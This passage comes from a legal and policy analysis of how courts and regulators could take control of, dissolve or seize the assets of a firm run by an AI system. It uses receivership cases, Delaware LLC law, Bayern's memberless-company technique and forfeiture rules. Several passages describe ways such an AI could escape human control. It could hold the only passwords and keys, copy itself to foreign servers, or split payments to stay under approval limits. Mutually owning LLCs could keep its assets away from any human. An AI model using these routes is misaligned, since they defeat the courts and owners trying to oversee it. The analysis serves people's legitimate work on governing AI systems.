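| Case | Who acted, and on what ground | Time to take control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | A judge, at the SEC's request, over alleged fraud | Same day | Businesses closed, with recoveries still arriving 14 years later |
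| Silicon Valley Bank | State regulator and the FDIC, after a bank run | One day after the run | Sold after 17 days |
| Gazprom Germania | Economy ministry, over an unapproved foreign buyer | Four days after Gazprom's exit | State ownership after seven months |
| Nexperia | A court, at the directors' request, over doubts about management | Same day | Still split after 13 months |

### What a receiver of an AI-run firm would have to seize

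In each of these cases, the receiver took over a business that mostly depended on what its employees knew. Some of them cooperated, but at Nexperia's Chinese plants many followed other orders. In the example firm, the AI system may have the passwords, the signing keys and the only working understanding of the business. No court is known to have put such a firm into receivership, so what follows is inferred from ordinary practice.

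Suppose the SEC persuades a judge that the example firm has sold fraudulent investments, and the judge orders the firm's managers to hand over its property to a receiver. The human member would be in contempt if he refused, but he has never had most of the passwords. The AI system has them and can't be jailed. The receiver should ask it to cooperate, and it might, but the plan has to work even if it doesn't.

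Nexperia's Chinese managers had about five months to move their machines out of the head office's reach. Software could do something similar in minutes. The receiver would therefore need a sealed order, kept off the public docket, and would have to serve it on all the main providers at once, without sending it to the firm's inbox first.

| Order | What to secure | Why at this point | Who must cooperate |
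|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machines on which the AI system runs, and its access to any rented model | It can no longer move money or copy itself from there | Cloud provider, AI company |
| 1, at the same minute | Bank deposits and stablecoins, $20m | Transfers take seconds and are hard to reverse | Bank, token issuers |
| 2 | Domain name, email and phone numbers | Other services send password resets there | Domain registrar, email and phone companies |
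| 3 | Signing keys, including the one for $4m in bitcoin | Anyone with a copy can use them | Nobody, if the receiver finds the key |
| 4 | Servers abroad, $5m | A second copy of the system may run there | Building operator, foreign court |
| 5 | Customers and contractors | They need to know whose instructions and bank details are genuine | Each of them |
| 6 | Records, code and model weights | The receiver needs them to run or sell the business | Cloud provider for stored copies |

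The cloud provider should first cut the machines' network connection, then copy their memory and disks, and only then shut them down. If it shuts them down first, any key that exists only in their working memory is lost, and nobody can ever spend the bitcoin it controls. Once the receiver has the key, the coins must be moved to a new wallet immediately, because there is no way to know how many copies of the old key exist.

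Signing keys also protect the firm's customers. A software company signs its updates so that customers' computers will accept them, and whoever has the key can send out code in the company's name. The receiver would have to cancel the old key and issue a new one, which requires help from the organisation that certified the old one.

Within hours, American banks, issuers and cloud providers could deliver the first $29m of the firm's wealth, made up of deposits, stablecoins and unused cloud credits. A freeze would block the same assets, but a receiver could also use them. The receiver could run the business on the credits, demand the contractors' unfinished work and license the firm's model. It is less likely to gain control of the servers abroad. If the operator there ignores the American order, a surviving copy of the system could go on dealing with customers, much as the Chinese unit did.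 Unlike that unit, the copy would lack the support of a friendly government, but it wouldn't have to persuade any staff to stay.

The receiver then has to decide what to do with the AI system. Without it, the firm may have nobody who knows why a price was set or which supplier is reliable. The FDIC could pay a bank's staff to stay for six weeks, but a receiver can't make that offer to software that wants the position for its own reasons, if it wants anything.

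A receiver might have one advantage over the FDIC. Employees who leave take their knowledge with them, whereas an AI system's instructions, notes and correspondence are usually stored as files. If the firm rents its model, the receiver could load those files into a fresh copy, give it no power to make payments, and check its answers against the bank statements. The copy could share the tendencies that made the first one a problem, so a person would have to approve each consequential step. The files may also have gaps. Andon Market's agent, Luna, forgot an attendance policy it had written itself.

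The firm's member would face the same difficulties even without a lawsuit. He can decide to replace the AI system at any time, unless the operating agreement forbids it, but he would still need to get the passwords.

### A human holding company above the AI

Some proposals would set up the firm from the start so that humans can take back control. In Brensing's proposed two-tier structure, a human-controlled holding company would be the director of the AI-run operating company, with a veto and the power to shut the business down. He has chosen Cyprus for the pilot because its law lets one company be the director of another.

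Because the holding company is already the director, it could take over from the AI system without asking a court. Brensing lists events that would suspend the system at once, such as a breach of criminal law, and others that would start a review, such as repeated complaints of harm. If the structure failed, the holding company would take direct control, disclose the company's activities and finances, and distribute the remaining assets according to the purposes in its articles.

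Those purposes limit what the human can take back. Half the profits would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy on AI governance, including the possible recognition of artificial entities. The other half would stay in the operating company, partly to expand its capabilities, so the AI-run company would grow richer and more capable each year. Brensing, who runs an AI rights project, also wants an arbitrary shutdown to damage the holding company's reputation and expose it to legal claims. He describes the aim as cooperation between humans and AI systems instead of human control. Whoever could stop the system would therefore have reasons to hesitate in a doubtful case.

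Brensing compares his plan with one by Okuno and Okuno (2025), who would use a series LLC, an American form in which one company contains several legally separate compartments. A master LLC would administer the AI model, and each use of it would have its own compartment, assets and liabilities, which protects the assets of one use from claims against another. The structure is less suited to taking back control, although whoever ran the master LLC could presumably switch off the model for every compartment at once. The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose would instead rely on outsiders to check its certificate.

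Nexperia shows the risk of relying on ownership to control a subsidiary. The Dutch parent owned the Chinese subsidiaries and had a court's backing, but local managers held the seals, the bank accounts and the machines. A holding company above an AI system would have the same weakness if only the software had the passwords. The holding company would need the cloud account in its own name, a bank mandate requiring its approval for large payments, and a bitcoin wallet requiring its signature as well as the system's.

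These arrangements would slow the firm down. The example firm spends $6m a month, so if the holding company had to approve every payment of $50,000 or more, it could face up to 120 approvals a month. The person responsible might soon start approving payments without checking them. The system could also split a large payment into small ones to avoid needing approval. A limit on total daily spending would be harder to evade. At $200,000 a day, roughly what the firm spends now, the $24m in its bank and crypto accounts would last at least four months, whatever the system did after it learned of a court order. But a growing firm would keep reaching that limit, and its owners would have a commercial reason to raise it.

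## Court-ordered dissolution of a company

A receiver may eventually return a firm to its owner, but dissolution leaves no firm to return, so lawyers sometimes call it the "corporate death penalty". People use both that phrase and the word "dissolution" for four events that have little in common.

| Event | Who starts it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative dissolution | A company registry | Unpaid annual tax or missing filings |
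| Dissolution at an owner's request | A member or shareholder | Usually a business that can no longer work as its owners agreed |
| Dissolution sought by the state | An attorney general or, in Britain, a minister | Serious abuse of the company's powers, or in Britain a public interest in ending it |
| Collapse after a conviction | Prosecutors, then regulators and customers | A crime, and a business that cannot survive the consequences |

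### Missed filings and quarrelling owners

Delaware cancels an LLC that goes three years without paying its annual tax of a few hundred dollars. No judge is involved, and the LLC need not have harmed anyone. This is by far the most common way for a company to end. In Britain hundreds of thousands of companies leave the register each year, nearly all without a court hearing. The owner of a Delaware LLC can revive it by paying the arrears, and the law then treats it as if it had never lapsed. British law is harsher, because anything a company still owns when the registrar strikes it off passes to the Crown. The former owners can usually have the company restored within six years. Neither rule is likely to affect an AI system that pays small bills on time.

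Owners who fall out can ask a court to dissolve their company, but judges rarely agree if the business still works. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, cites two rulings on LLCs. A Delaware judge wrote in 2009 that his court grants judicial dissolution "sparingly". A New York appeals court called it "a drastic remedy" in 2010, and said a deadlock justified it only if the company could not operate effectively under its operating agreement to achieve its purpose. According to Bayern, judges worry about destroying a productive business and about taking sides between owners who are equally to blame.

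A company has to be in serious trouble to meet that test. In a 2022 New York case, a judge let a dissolution suit continue against an LLC whose Caribbean property development had stalled for more than a decade, according to New York Law Journal's *Business Divorce and Judicial Dissolution Cases of 2022* (2023). A profitable LLC whose operating agreement puts software in charge would be operating as its owners had agreed.

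The owners can also limit their own power to dissolve the company. Bayern imagines four people who want an algorithm to run their company. They could write an operating agreement that requires all four to consent before anyone interferes with the algorithm, and promise each other not to seek dissolution. Delaware judges have enforced such promises between LLC members. The example firm's single member could dissolve it without going to court, unless he had signed an agreement that made this difficult.

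### What a government has to show

Bayern accepts that an LLC run by software would still be subject to outside regulation, and that the state could try to dissolve it. In Delaware, where the example firm is registered, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's certificate of formation for "abuse or misuse" of its powers, privileges or existence. Delaware judges have looked for a sustained course of fraud or lawbreaking, so one offence would probably not be enough.

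New York's attorney general can ask a court to dissolve a corporation that obtained its charter by fraud, exceeded its lawful powers, did business in a "persistently fraudulent or illegal manner" or abused its powers contrary to public policy. But a New York court would not normally dissolve a Delaware company. It could only stop the company from doing business in New York.

The British ground for winding up a company is wider. If the business secretary concludes from an official investigation that winding up a company is expedient in the public interest, the Insolvency Service, a government agency, can petition the court. The judge decides whether winding up would be "just and equitable". The company may be solvent, and nobody has to prove a crime. Judges have wound up companies that misled customers, and have counted missing records and a refusal to cooperate with investigators against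 a company. A minister might argue that a firm with no responsible human in charge is in itself against the public interest. A judge would probably want evidence of harm as well, and a firm with good records and satisfied customers would have a strong defence.

Such cases are rare compared with the routine removals. The New York Law Journal's review of 2022 calls the attorney general's attempt to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA) "a major departure from the norm". The other three cases it highlights were disputes between owners.

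### The National Rifle Association

The NRA, an American gun-rights group with more than five million members, has been a New York nonprofit since 1871. In August 2020 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, sued it and four of its officers. She alleged that the officers had diverted millions of dollars for their own benefit, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Supreme Court Shoots Down New York Attorney General's Bid* (2022). She asked the court to dissolve the NRA and direct its assets to charitable uses consistent with its mission, as Nonprofit Issues' *NY AG May Not Sue to Dissolve National Rifle Association* reports.

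Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the dissolution claims on 2 March 2022, before any trial. He reasoned in *People v. Nat'l Rifle Ass'n* that the alleged misconduct had mainly harmed the NRA, its members and its donors, and that other claims in the lawsuit could remedy that harm. James had not alleged that the misconduct benefited the NRA, that the NRA existed primarily to carry it out, or that the NRA could not continue its legitimate work. Cohen also gave weight to the members' freedom of speech and assembly. He wrote that state-imposed dissolution "should be the last option, not the first", as quoted in The NonProfit Times' *Judge Rules N.Y. Can't Dissolve NRA*.

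The lawsuit continued without the dissolution claims, and in 2024 a jury ordered the NRA's former leader, Wayne LaPierre, to repay more than $4m.

Cohen was a trial judge, so his ruling does not bind other courts, but his questions show how a case against the example firm might go. In that example, $3m of the firm's deposits came from fraud and $9m from honest sales. The fraud would have benefited the firm and harmed the public, so the case for dissolution would be stronger than it was against the NRA. But the firm would not exist primarily to commit fraud, and it could continue its honest business under new management. A judge who regarded dissolution as a last resort would probably order repayment and put someone else in charge of the firm.

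### The Trump Organization

In September 2023 another New York judge did order something close to dissolution. James had sued Donald Trump and his companies under a statute against persistent business fraud, which requires proving fewer elements than an ordinary fraud claim. Justice Arthur Engoron found that they had repeatedly given lenders and insurers statements that overvalued Trump's assets by between $812m and $2.2bn. Before the trial on the remaining claims, he cancelled the companies' business certificates and told the two sides to propose receivers to manage the dissolution.

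It was unclear what this meant. The New York law under which the companies had filed the certificates mainly deals with trading names, and a company does not need a trading name to exist. The next day one of Trump's lawyers asked whether buildings such as Trump Tower would be sold or merely managed, and Engoron left the question open, according to Malay Mail (2023). Good Morning America reported that companies outside New York could keep operating. The order also put the companies' borrowing at risk. On 5 October Engoron told them to report any default notice a lender sent because of the order (Runyeon, 2023, *Trump's 'Canceled' Cos. Ordered To Report Status, Defaults*).

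An appeals judge suspended the cancellation on 6 October, ten days after Engoron had ordered it, Legal Dive reports. In February 2024 Engoron withdrew the cancellation as no longer necessary. In the same decision he described the fraud as "a venial sin, not a mortal sin", as Just Security notes. The withdrawal left Trump's control of his New York businesses largely intact, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Keeps NY Empire Intact as Judge Rescinds Asset-Sale Order* (2024).

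The appeals court therefore never decided whether the cancellation was lawful. New York Appellate Division's *People v Trump* (2025) mentions the cancellation only as part of the case's history. The court threw out the financial penalty of about $465m, which two of the five judges considered an excessive fine, but kept the other restrictions. In April 2026 Trump asked the state's highest court to dismiss the rest of the case, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump seeks to wipe away entire New York civil fraud judgement* (2026).

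Milder orders had more effect. Since November 2022 an independent monitor had overseen the companies, which could not dispose of non-cash assets without first telling the court and the attorney general. After the trial Engoron extended the monitor's term by three years and ordered the companies to appoint a compliance director. An AI-run firm under similar orders would have to show its accounts to an outsider and would have more trouble moving its servers or selling its model unnoticed. But the notice requirement did not cover cash, the asset an AI system could move most easily.

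### Convictions after Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, collapsed in 2002 without a court ordering it to dissolve. Prosecutors had charged it over the destruction of documents about its client Enron. Once a jury convicted it, it could no longer audit public companies, which for such a firm "amounted to death", according to *Indicting Corporations Revisited*. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

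Prosecutors concluded that charging a large company could destroy it, and often settled instead. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested that belief and found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from his draft. Of 51 convicted companies, 36 were still trading under the same name on the same stock exchange, 11 had merged or found a buyer on favourable terms, and four had failed, in his view for other reasons.

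The 51 are not a random sample. Because prosecutors feared another Andersen, they may have settled with the companies that a conviction was most likely to ruin, which would leave those companies out of the count. Markoff would still spare companies whose core business a conviction threatens. Samuel Buell, one of the Andersen prosecutors, thinks the big accounting firms were exceptionally vulnerable because they sold assurance that other companies' books were reliable, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*. The example firm sells software, and its customers might not care about a conviction unless it made the product illegal or unsafe to buy.

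A conviction may also do no more damage to a company's reputation than a settlement would. Cindy Alexander and Jennifer Arlen argue in *Does Conviction Matter?* that after either one, a company can make further crime less likely by replacing its managers, reforming its governance and hiring a monitor. At the example firm, the manager to replace would be the AI system, so customers would have reason to ask whether the owner had really replaced it.

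Andersen's people soon found other work after the firm collapsed. Many partners and clients moved to rival firms within months, sometimes a whole office at a time. An AI system would move more easily because it would need only another company to run, not a new employer.

### Who gets what is left

Ramirez's *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability* compares corporations to the killer robot in *The Terminator* and treats the corporate death penalty as a way to contain them. Ramirez quotes an old warning that society had created "a class of artificial beings" that would soon master it. Dissolution destroys a company, but the owners of an ordinary one still get whatever is left after its debts are paid.

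Suppose a Delaware judge cancels the example firm's certificate and appoints a trustee to wind it up. The trustee finds the bitcoin key and collects the $24m in bank deposits and crypto-assets. The cloud credits, servers and contractors' promises cost $16m but are hard to sell quickly, so assume they bring in $6m. The trustee pays $3m to creditors and $1m in costs out of this $30m, and the remaining $26m goes to the member.

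He has lost $14m, mostly because of the forced sale, and the state has gained nothing except any tax or fine among the debts. He can form a new LLC in a day, for a filing fee of roughly $100, and put the same software in charge of the $26m. If nobody bought the firm's code and model, the trustee might hand him those too. The state would have to start a new case against a company that had not yet done anything wrong. James spent 19 months on the NRA dissolution claims before she lost them.

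A court can try to prevent a replacement company by restricting the people involved. Engoron barred Trump from serving as an officer or director of a New York company for three years, and British courts can disqualify a company director for up to 15 years. Such a ban has to name a person, so the example firm's member could comply with it and ask a relative to set up the next company. A judge could also forbid him to let this particular AI system manage his money, but someone would have to check which system was making the decisions.

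### Where dissolution helps

Dissolution can still do some things that a fine cannot. Once an LLC has dissolved, its managers may act for it only to wind it up, so the AI system could no longer order another $9m of cloud credits in its name. A supplier who knew of the dissolution would have trouble enforcing such an order. When a court supervises the winding up, the court's trustee also gets the records and decides who gets paid. Under Delaware law, members who knowingly take a payout that leaves the LLC unable to pay its debts can be required to return it for up to three years afterwards.

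Some of what a company has built up also disappears with it or is hard to transfer. A licence to move money usually belongs to one company, and many compute contracts forbid the customer from transferring them. The member's new LLC would have to apply for its own licence and negotiate new contracts. For a firm that relied on a scarce data-centre lease, losing the lease could matter more than the $14m, although it would add expense and delay rather than stop the business permanently.

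Dissolution can also help a government that already has a claim, because a company being wound up pays its debts before its owners receive anything. If a court had fined the firm in the example above $26m, the trustee would pay the fine and the member would get nothing. The government would get the money through the fine, and the winding up would ensure that the firm paid it before its owner took the money out.

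Nonprofits are an exception to the rule that owners get the remainder. If James had won, the NRA's assets would have gone to other charitable uses, not to its leaders or members. Dissolving a foundation run by an AI system could likewise put the foundation's money permanently under other people's control, if the court chose recipients that the system did not run. An LLC that has lost all its members also has no owner to receive the remainder.

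## Companies without members, and who gets their assets

Dissolving the example firm would return about $26m to its member, who could start again with the same software. If he had already left, the company would have no owner to pay. Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American statutes let an LLC continue without members, with software in charge. Most of the debate has been over whether a court would tolerate such a company. Few participants ask who would receive its money, although the answer might give a state a way to take lawfully earned wealth.

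### Leaving a company to its software

Bayern's technique has four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as a software system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the system's hardware and any intellectual property rights in it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC without members.

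The software can then make contracts, own property and go to court through the company. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) calls this at least "a very close surrogate" of legal personhood. The software does not have to be intelligent, and a simple program that brokers cloud storage would qualify.

A founder might give up ownership to avoid tax. Fagan quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked why anyone would own an AI system and pay tax when they could "renounce ownership, and enjoy its services tax-free". The federal rules that classify American LLCs for tax cover companies with one or more owners, but not companies with none.

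The operating agreement has to bind the company after the last human leaves. In two recent New York cases, appeals judges held that an LLC that has not signed its own operating agreement is not bound by it, according to SGR Law's *NY LLCs Not Automatically Bound to Operating Agreement* (2025). A founder could avoid this by signing for the company before leaving. Under Delaware's statute, the agreement binds the company whether or not it signs.

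### How long a company can go without members

American LLC statutes usually set a time limit after the last member leaves. Many follow the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute for states to adopt.

| Statute | Default limit | What prevents dissolution |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform act | 90 consecutive days without members | A new member joins |
| Iowa | 90 consecutive days | The last member or a legal representative names a new member, who consents |
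| New York | 180 days | The last member's legal representative agrees to continue the company and to the admission of a new member |
| Delaware | 90 days | Much as in New York, or a new member joins under a clause written for this situation |
| Virginia | None, on Bayern's reading in 2019 | Nothing needed |

The limits matter most to owners who make no plans. Farrell Fritz's *Trouble Down on the Farm* describes an Iowa LLC whose operating agreement did not change the state's default rules on the death of a sole member.

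An operating agreement can probably override the uniform act's 90-day limit. The act lists the rules that an agreement may not change, and Bayern points out that the 90-day rule is not among them. The drafters' comment treats only dissolution by a court or a registry as mandatory. A founder could therefore replace 90 days with 100 years, or delete the limit.

The New York and Delaware statutes instead provide that an LLC dissolves when it has no members, unless someone joins within the statutory period. An agreement may set a longer period, but neither statute clearly allows it to remove the need for a new member. Setting a 100-year period would have almost the same effect as removing that need, if a judge accepted it. No court is known to have ruled on the point.

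### Scherer's objections

The main case against the technique is in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), where Scherer argues that courts would not let an LLC outlive its last member in this way. He relies partly on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so in his view a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute keeps a memberless company alive for a time. If the definition permits six months without members, a judge cannot use it to set a limit. Since 1953 the drafting rules for uniform acts have also warned against putting substantive rules into definitions.

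Scherer also argues that the uniform act recognises only companies run by members or managers. Bayern answers that the act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed. Every LLC therefore fits one of the two labels, whoever makes its decisions.

Bayern has the stronger argument about a short gap without members, but his case for a permanent one is weaker. Legislatures allow the gap so that someone can find a new member. The uniform act also lets people form a "shelf" company, which has no members until someone wants to use it. Bayern cites shelf companies as proof that drafters had memberless LLCs in mind, but concedes that they differ from a company that does business by itself. Delaware's statute also defines an LLC as having at least one member, so the same dispute could arise over the example firm.

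Another objection is that the law was meant to keep humans in ultimate control. Scherer takes it as a strong sign of this that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her". Bayern responds that drafters often use such pronouns in passages that also cover companies, and that companies have managed other companies for decades. He sees the history of business law as a steady expansion, in which even the one-owner company was once controversial. He also cites Delaware's policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". That policy offers less support once the last member has gone, because a judge would have no owners' freedom to protect.

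*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several states have since changed their business law to accommodate companies operated entirely through code. Idaho and Utah, however, have passed laws against AI personhood, which *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes as a reaction to efforts to extend personhood to animals, nature and AI. A judge in either state could cite these laws as evidence of public policy.

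Scherer's broadest objection is that the result would be absurd. Bayern answers with the example of a robot's LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and sue. Bayern asks what wrong they have suffered and what dissolution would achieve. He doubts that a judge would return the house to the seller, who has already been paid, or let the state seize it.

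The example gives judges good reason to leave past transactions alone. It is a weaker reason to keep the company going, because dissolution does not reverse past sales. Whoever wound up the company would sell the house for $390,000 and pay the debts. Finding someone to receive the rest would be difficult, and Bayern leaves open who that should be.

### Fallbacks

If a court insisted that every LLC have a member, two LLCs could own each other. The founder sets up companies A and B, gives both an operating agreement that puts software in charge, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Delaware bars a corporation from voting its own shares through a company it controls, but LLC statutes typically contain no such rule. Software that already ran one company could set up such a pair itself. LoPucki quotes Bayern's comparison of legal personhood to fire, which "can be granted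 by anyone who already has it", and thinks software-controlled companies would make AI more dangerous.

The loop also keeps the money away from humans. If a court dissolved A, the $26m remainder would go to its only member, B, where the same software would control it. A court would have to act against both companies, which the founder could have registered in different states.

Bayern's other fallback keeps human members but makes them powerless. A founder could pay 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to become members, and require 990 of them to agree to any change. Eleven opponents could then block a change, and the founder could pay 20 members to promise to vote against everything. If the members also had a right to the company's money, each would receive $26,000 when it dissolved. That might persuade many of them to ask a judge to dissolve it, so the founder would probably give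 them no such right.

Founders could also lie about whether a company has members. LLCs do not normally file their operating agreements with the state, so outsiders would first have to discover the arrangement. Bayern notes that a founder could rewrite the agreement during a lawsuit or falsely name someone as a member. Naming a real person is risky for the software, because that person or their creditors might claim the $40m.

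New York's LLC Transparency Act, which took effect in January 2026, is meant to make owners easier to identify. It is the only state law of its kind, according to Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* The act borrows its definitions from the federal reporting law, and the Treasury exempted American companies from that law in 2025, so the act may not cover an LLC formed in New York or Delaware.

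### Lawsuits that nobody answers

Bayern accepts that the state could seek to dissolve such a company, and also concedes that its software would need to be "smart enough to know how to hire a lawyer". A company can appear in an American federal court only through a lawyer, and if it does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can win by default. Bayern proposes that the founder put a lawyer on retainer, with authority only to defend the company.

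Default judgments would help a swindler who invented a debt and sued, hoping nobody would reply, as much as they would help a government with a genuine claim. The example firm's AI system negotiates contracts and pays suppliers, so it could presumably also hire a lawyer to answer a lawsuit.

### Nobody notices the deadline

A memberless company that reaches its time limit and dissolves remains a legal person while it is wound up. Bayern points out that winding up can take years, that people who are not members can carry it out, and that software could direct them.

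No official would know that the limit had passed, because Delaware does not ask LLCs to name their members and the state's register would not change. The bank would keep making payments. The AI system might be the only party aware that the company was supposed to stop trading.

The limit would also come late. At $6m a month, the example firm would spend about $18m during the 90 days, three-quarters of the $24m in its bank and crypto accounts.

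### Former owners with a right to the money

The uniform act largely settles who takes over a company without members. The last member's legal representative may wind up the company. If the representative does not, the transferees, who have a right to the company's payouts but no say in running it, can appoint someone. Any one of them can also ask a court to do so. Whatever remains after the company pays its creditors goes to the transferees.

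A member who withdraws becomes a transferee by default. In a state that follows the uniform act, the founder of a supposedly ownerless company would therefore keep the right to all of its surplus, unless he had given up or transferred that right. His creditors could also pursue it.

Heirs are in a similar position. Rutledge (2021), in *Adding Insult to Death*, explains that, unless the operating agreement provides otherwise, a dead member's heirs cannot take part in management and can seldom cash in the investment. If software ran the company, they could wait years for money that would eventually be theirs.

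### The example firm under Delaware's statute

Delaware has not adopted the uniform act. The table shows how Delaware's LLC Act would apply to the example firm if the member withdrew and left the AI system in charge.

| Section | Default rule | Effect on the firm | What the section does not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-603 | A member may not resign before the winding up unless the agreement allows it | The member must first amend the agreement | Nothing important here |
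| 18-604 | A member who resigns is owed the fair value of his interest within a reasonable time | The firm owes him perhaps $37m, after $3m of debts | How to value a firm that only one AI system knows how to run |
| 18-801 | The company dissolves if it has no members, unless someone joins within 90 days or another agreed period | It dissolves on day 90, or much later if the agreement allows | Whether the period can be 100 years |
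| 18-803 | A manager winds up the company or, if there is none, the members or someone they approve; a court can step in if a member, a manager, or their representative or assignee asks | Nobody obvious can act or apply | Who can ask when none of these people exists |
| 18-804 | Creditors come first, then former members with unpaid claims, then members | The creditors get $3m | Who gets the rest if there are no members or claimants |

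If the member changed only the rule on resignation, the firm would not really be ownerless. He could demand about $37m the day after he left, and the firm could not pay that without selling nearly everything. If he waited until it had dissolved, he could claim all $26m left after creditors and winding-up costs were paid.

Suppose he had followed Bayern's technique with a good lawyer's help. The agreement waives his payment, assigns his rights to nobody and lets the firm go 100 years without members. Several years later a Delaware judge cancels the firm's certificate and appoints a trustee, as in the earlier example. The trustee again has $26m left but no one to give it to, because the statute's last category of recipients is members and the firm has none.

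The gap in section 18-803 is less serious. In 2015 a Delaware judge held that the Court of Chancery keeps a general power to dissolve an LLC on grounds of fairness, even at the request of someone the statute does not list. A trustee appointed in this way would control the money without owning it, and would still need to know who should receive the remainder.

### $26m without an owner

A court could return the money to the former member, even though he had tried to give it up. When a trust fails because it has no valid beneficiary, its property usually returns to whoever set it up, and the court might treat the company the same way.

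The state also has a claim, supported by an unusual Supreme Court case from 1890. Congress had dissolved the Mormon Church's corporation three years earlier, during its campaign against polygamy. The Court accepted that the property of a dissolved business belongs to its shareholders once the debts are paid. The church's corporation had no shareholders, so the Court held that the government could direct its personal property to similar charitable purposes. Congress gave the property back within six years. A memberless LLC is a business, but like the church's corporation it would have no shareholders, so a Delaware judge could follow either the Court's rule for businesses or its reasoning about the church.

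Unclaimed-property law is a weaker tool. American states require banks and other custodians to hand property over to the state after its owner has shown no interest in it for a set period, often three to five years. The state usually holds it as a caretaker, and the owner can reclaim it at any time. A firm whose software made payments every day would never appear dormant. If a trustee handed over the $26m after a winding up, the state might keep it indefinitely because nobody could show a right to it. If the trustee had not found the key to the $4m in bitcoin, there would be no custodian to report it.

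English law settles the question more firmly. Under a rule now in the Companies Act 2006, the Crown gets the property of a company that is struck off or that dissolves after a winding up. Lawyers call such property *bona vacantia*, Latin for ownerless goods. In England, dissolution comes at the end of a winding up, when the company leaves the register, so creditors and owners should already have received what they are due. The Crown needs no offence or court order to take the property. It can refuse property it does not want, such as contaminated land, and creditors and former owners can ask a court to restore the company.

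The rule takes effect only when a company leaves the register, and software could avoid that by filing accounts on time. An English company also needs at least one human director, although Bayern, Burri and colleagues have examined how far British companies and limited liability partnerships, and German and Swiss companies, could run autonomously. Under Fagan's rule of first possession, whoever broke into an ownerless bitcoin wallet might be allowed to keep the bitcoin, but under English law they would be taking the Crown's property.

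If American courts followed the English approach, a state could acquire the example firm's remaining assets without proving that the money came from crime. It would probably not have to pay compensation either, since nobody would have a property right to lose. The former member would have no grounds to object if he had validly given up his interest.

An AI system could easily avoid that outcome by finding a member. Delaware lawyers already write agreements under which a named person automatically joins an LLC when its last member leaves. Lenders often insist on such a clause to keep a borrower's company from dissolving, and the replacement member typically has no right to the company's profits. The example firm's agreement could name a paid stand-in or a friendly foundation. If it also gave a foundation the right to the remaining assets, the $26m would have an owner, and the state would again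 need a legal ground to take it.

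## Owners' rights, due process and pressure from those who depend on the firm

Even when a government has legal grounds to take a firm's money, it must give the people who lose it a way to object. In the United States, due process usually means notice of the case, a hearing before a judge, reasons for the decision and an appeal. These rights seldom prevent the first seizure or freeze, and people who depend on the firm can sometimes protect it better by pressuring politicians.

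### When the owner gets a hearing

Whether an owner gets a hearing before or after a seizure depends mostly on whether the owner could hide the property. The rule for land and buildings comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993). Police found about 89 pounds of marijuana in Good's house in Hawaii in 1985, and he pleaded guilty to a drug offence. More than four years later, federal prosecutors sued to forfeit the house. A magistrate approved the seizure without hearing from Good, and the government began collecting his tenants' rent of $900 a month. The Court held that, without an emergency, Good should have had notice and a hearing first, because a house cannot be moved and prosecutors can prevent its sale by registering a notice of the lawsuit. The majority also noted that the government stood to gain from the outcome.

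Congress went further in 2000 with section 985 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which ordinarily leaves owners in possession of land and buildings until a court orders forfeiture. If the example firm owned a data-centre building, it could keep the building during the case, though not necessarily the machines inside.

Officials may seize movable property before holding a hearing. *Culley v. Marshall* (2024) concerned two women, Halima Culley and Lena Sutton, who had lent their cars to other people. Alabama police found drugs in both cars and seized them in February 2019. Culley waited 20 months to get hers back, and Sutton waited 15. They argued that the Constitution entitled them to an early hearing on who should keep the cars while the cases ran. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them six to three, holding that the Constitution requires only a timely forfeiture hearing. Judges assess a delay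 by its length, the reason for it, whether the owner asked for a faster hearing and whether the delay harmed the owner's case.

Five of the nine justices nevertheless wrote or joined opinions critical of current forfeiture practice. Justice Sotomayor's dissent pointed out that police and prosecutors in 32 states and the federal system keep the proceeds for their own budgets. A firm with $12m in cash and nobody to defend it would be a tempting target. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, doubted that history justified seizing property before a hearing outside shipping, customs and tax cases. In the early republic a ship could sail out of American courts' jurisdiction, and its owners might never have been subject to it, so seizing the ship was sometimes the only remedy. He asked how that reasoning could apply when the government can sue the wrongdoer. The reasoning fits an ownerless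 firm run by software, which may have no one to sue, better than it fits a mother who lent her son a car.

The forfeiture statute itself protects owners before prosecutors file a case. A judge can restrain property for up to 14 days without telling the owner if there is probable cause and a warning would put the property at risk. A longer order requires a hearing, at which prosecutors must show a "substantial probability" that they will win.

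An owner can also ask for seized property back while the case continues. The owner must have sufficient ties to the community and show that the seizure causes substantial hardship, such as stopping a business from functioning. That hardship must outweigh the risk that the property will disappear. The government can generally keep cash and electronic funds unless they are the assets of a legitimate business. If the agency does not return the property within 15 days of the request, the owner can petition a judge, who normally has 30 days to decide.

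The example firm might therefore wait 45 days, during which it would normally spend $9m. It could easily show hardship, since it could not pay for its servers. It would have more trouble with the other tests, because a firm run only by software has few ties to any community and could send returned money abroad within minutes.

### What an innocent owner can keep

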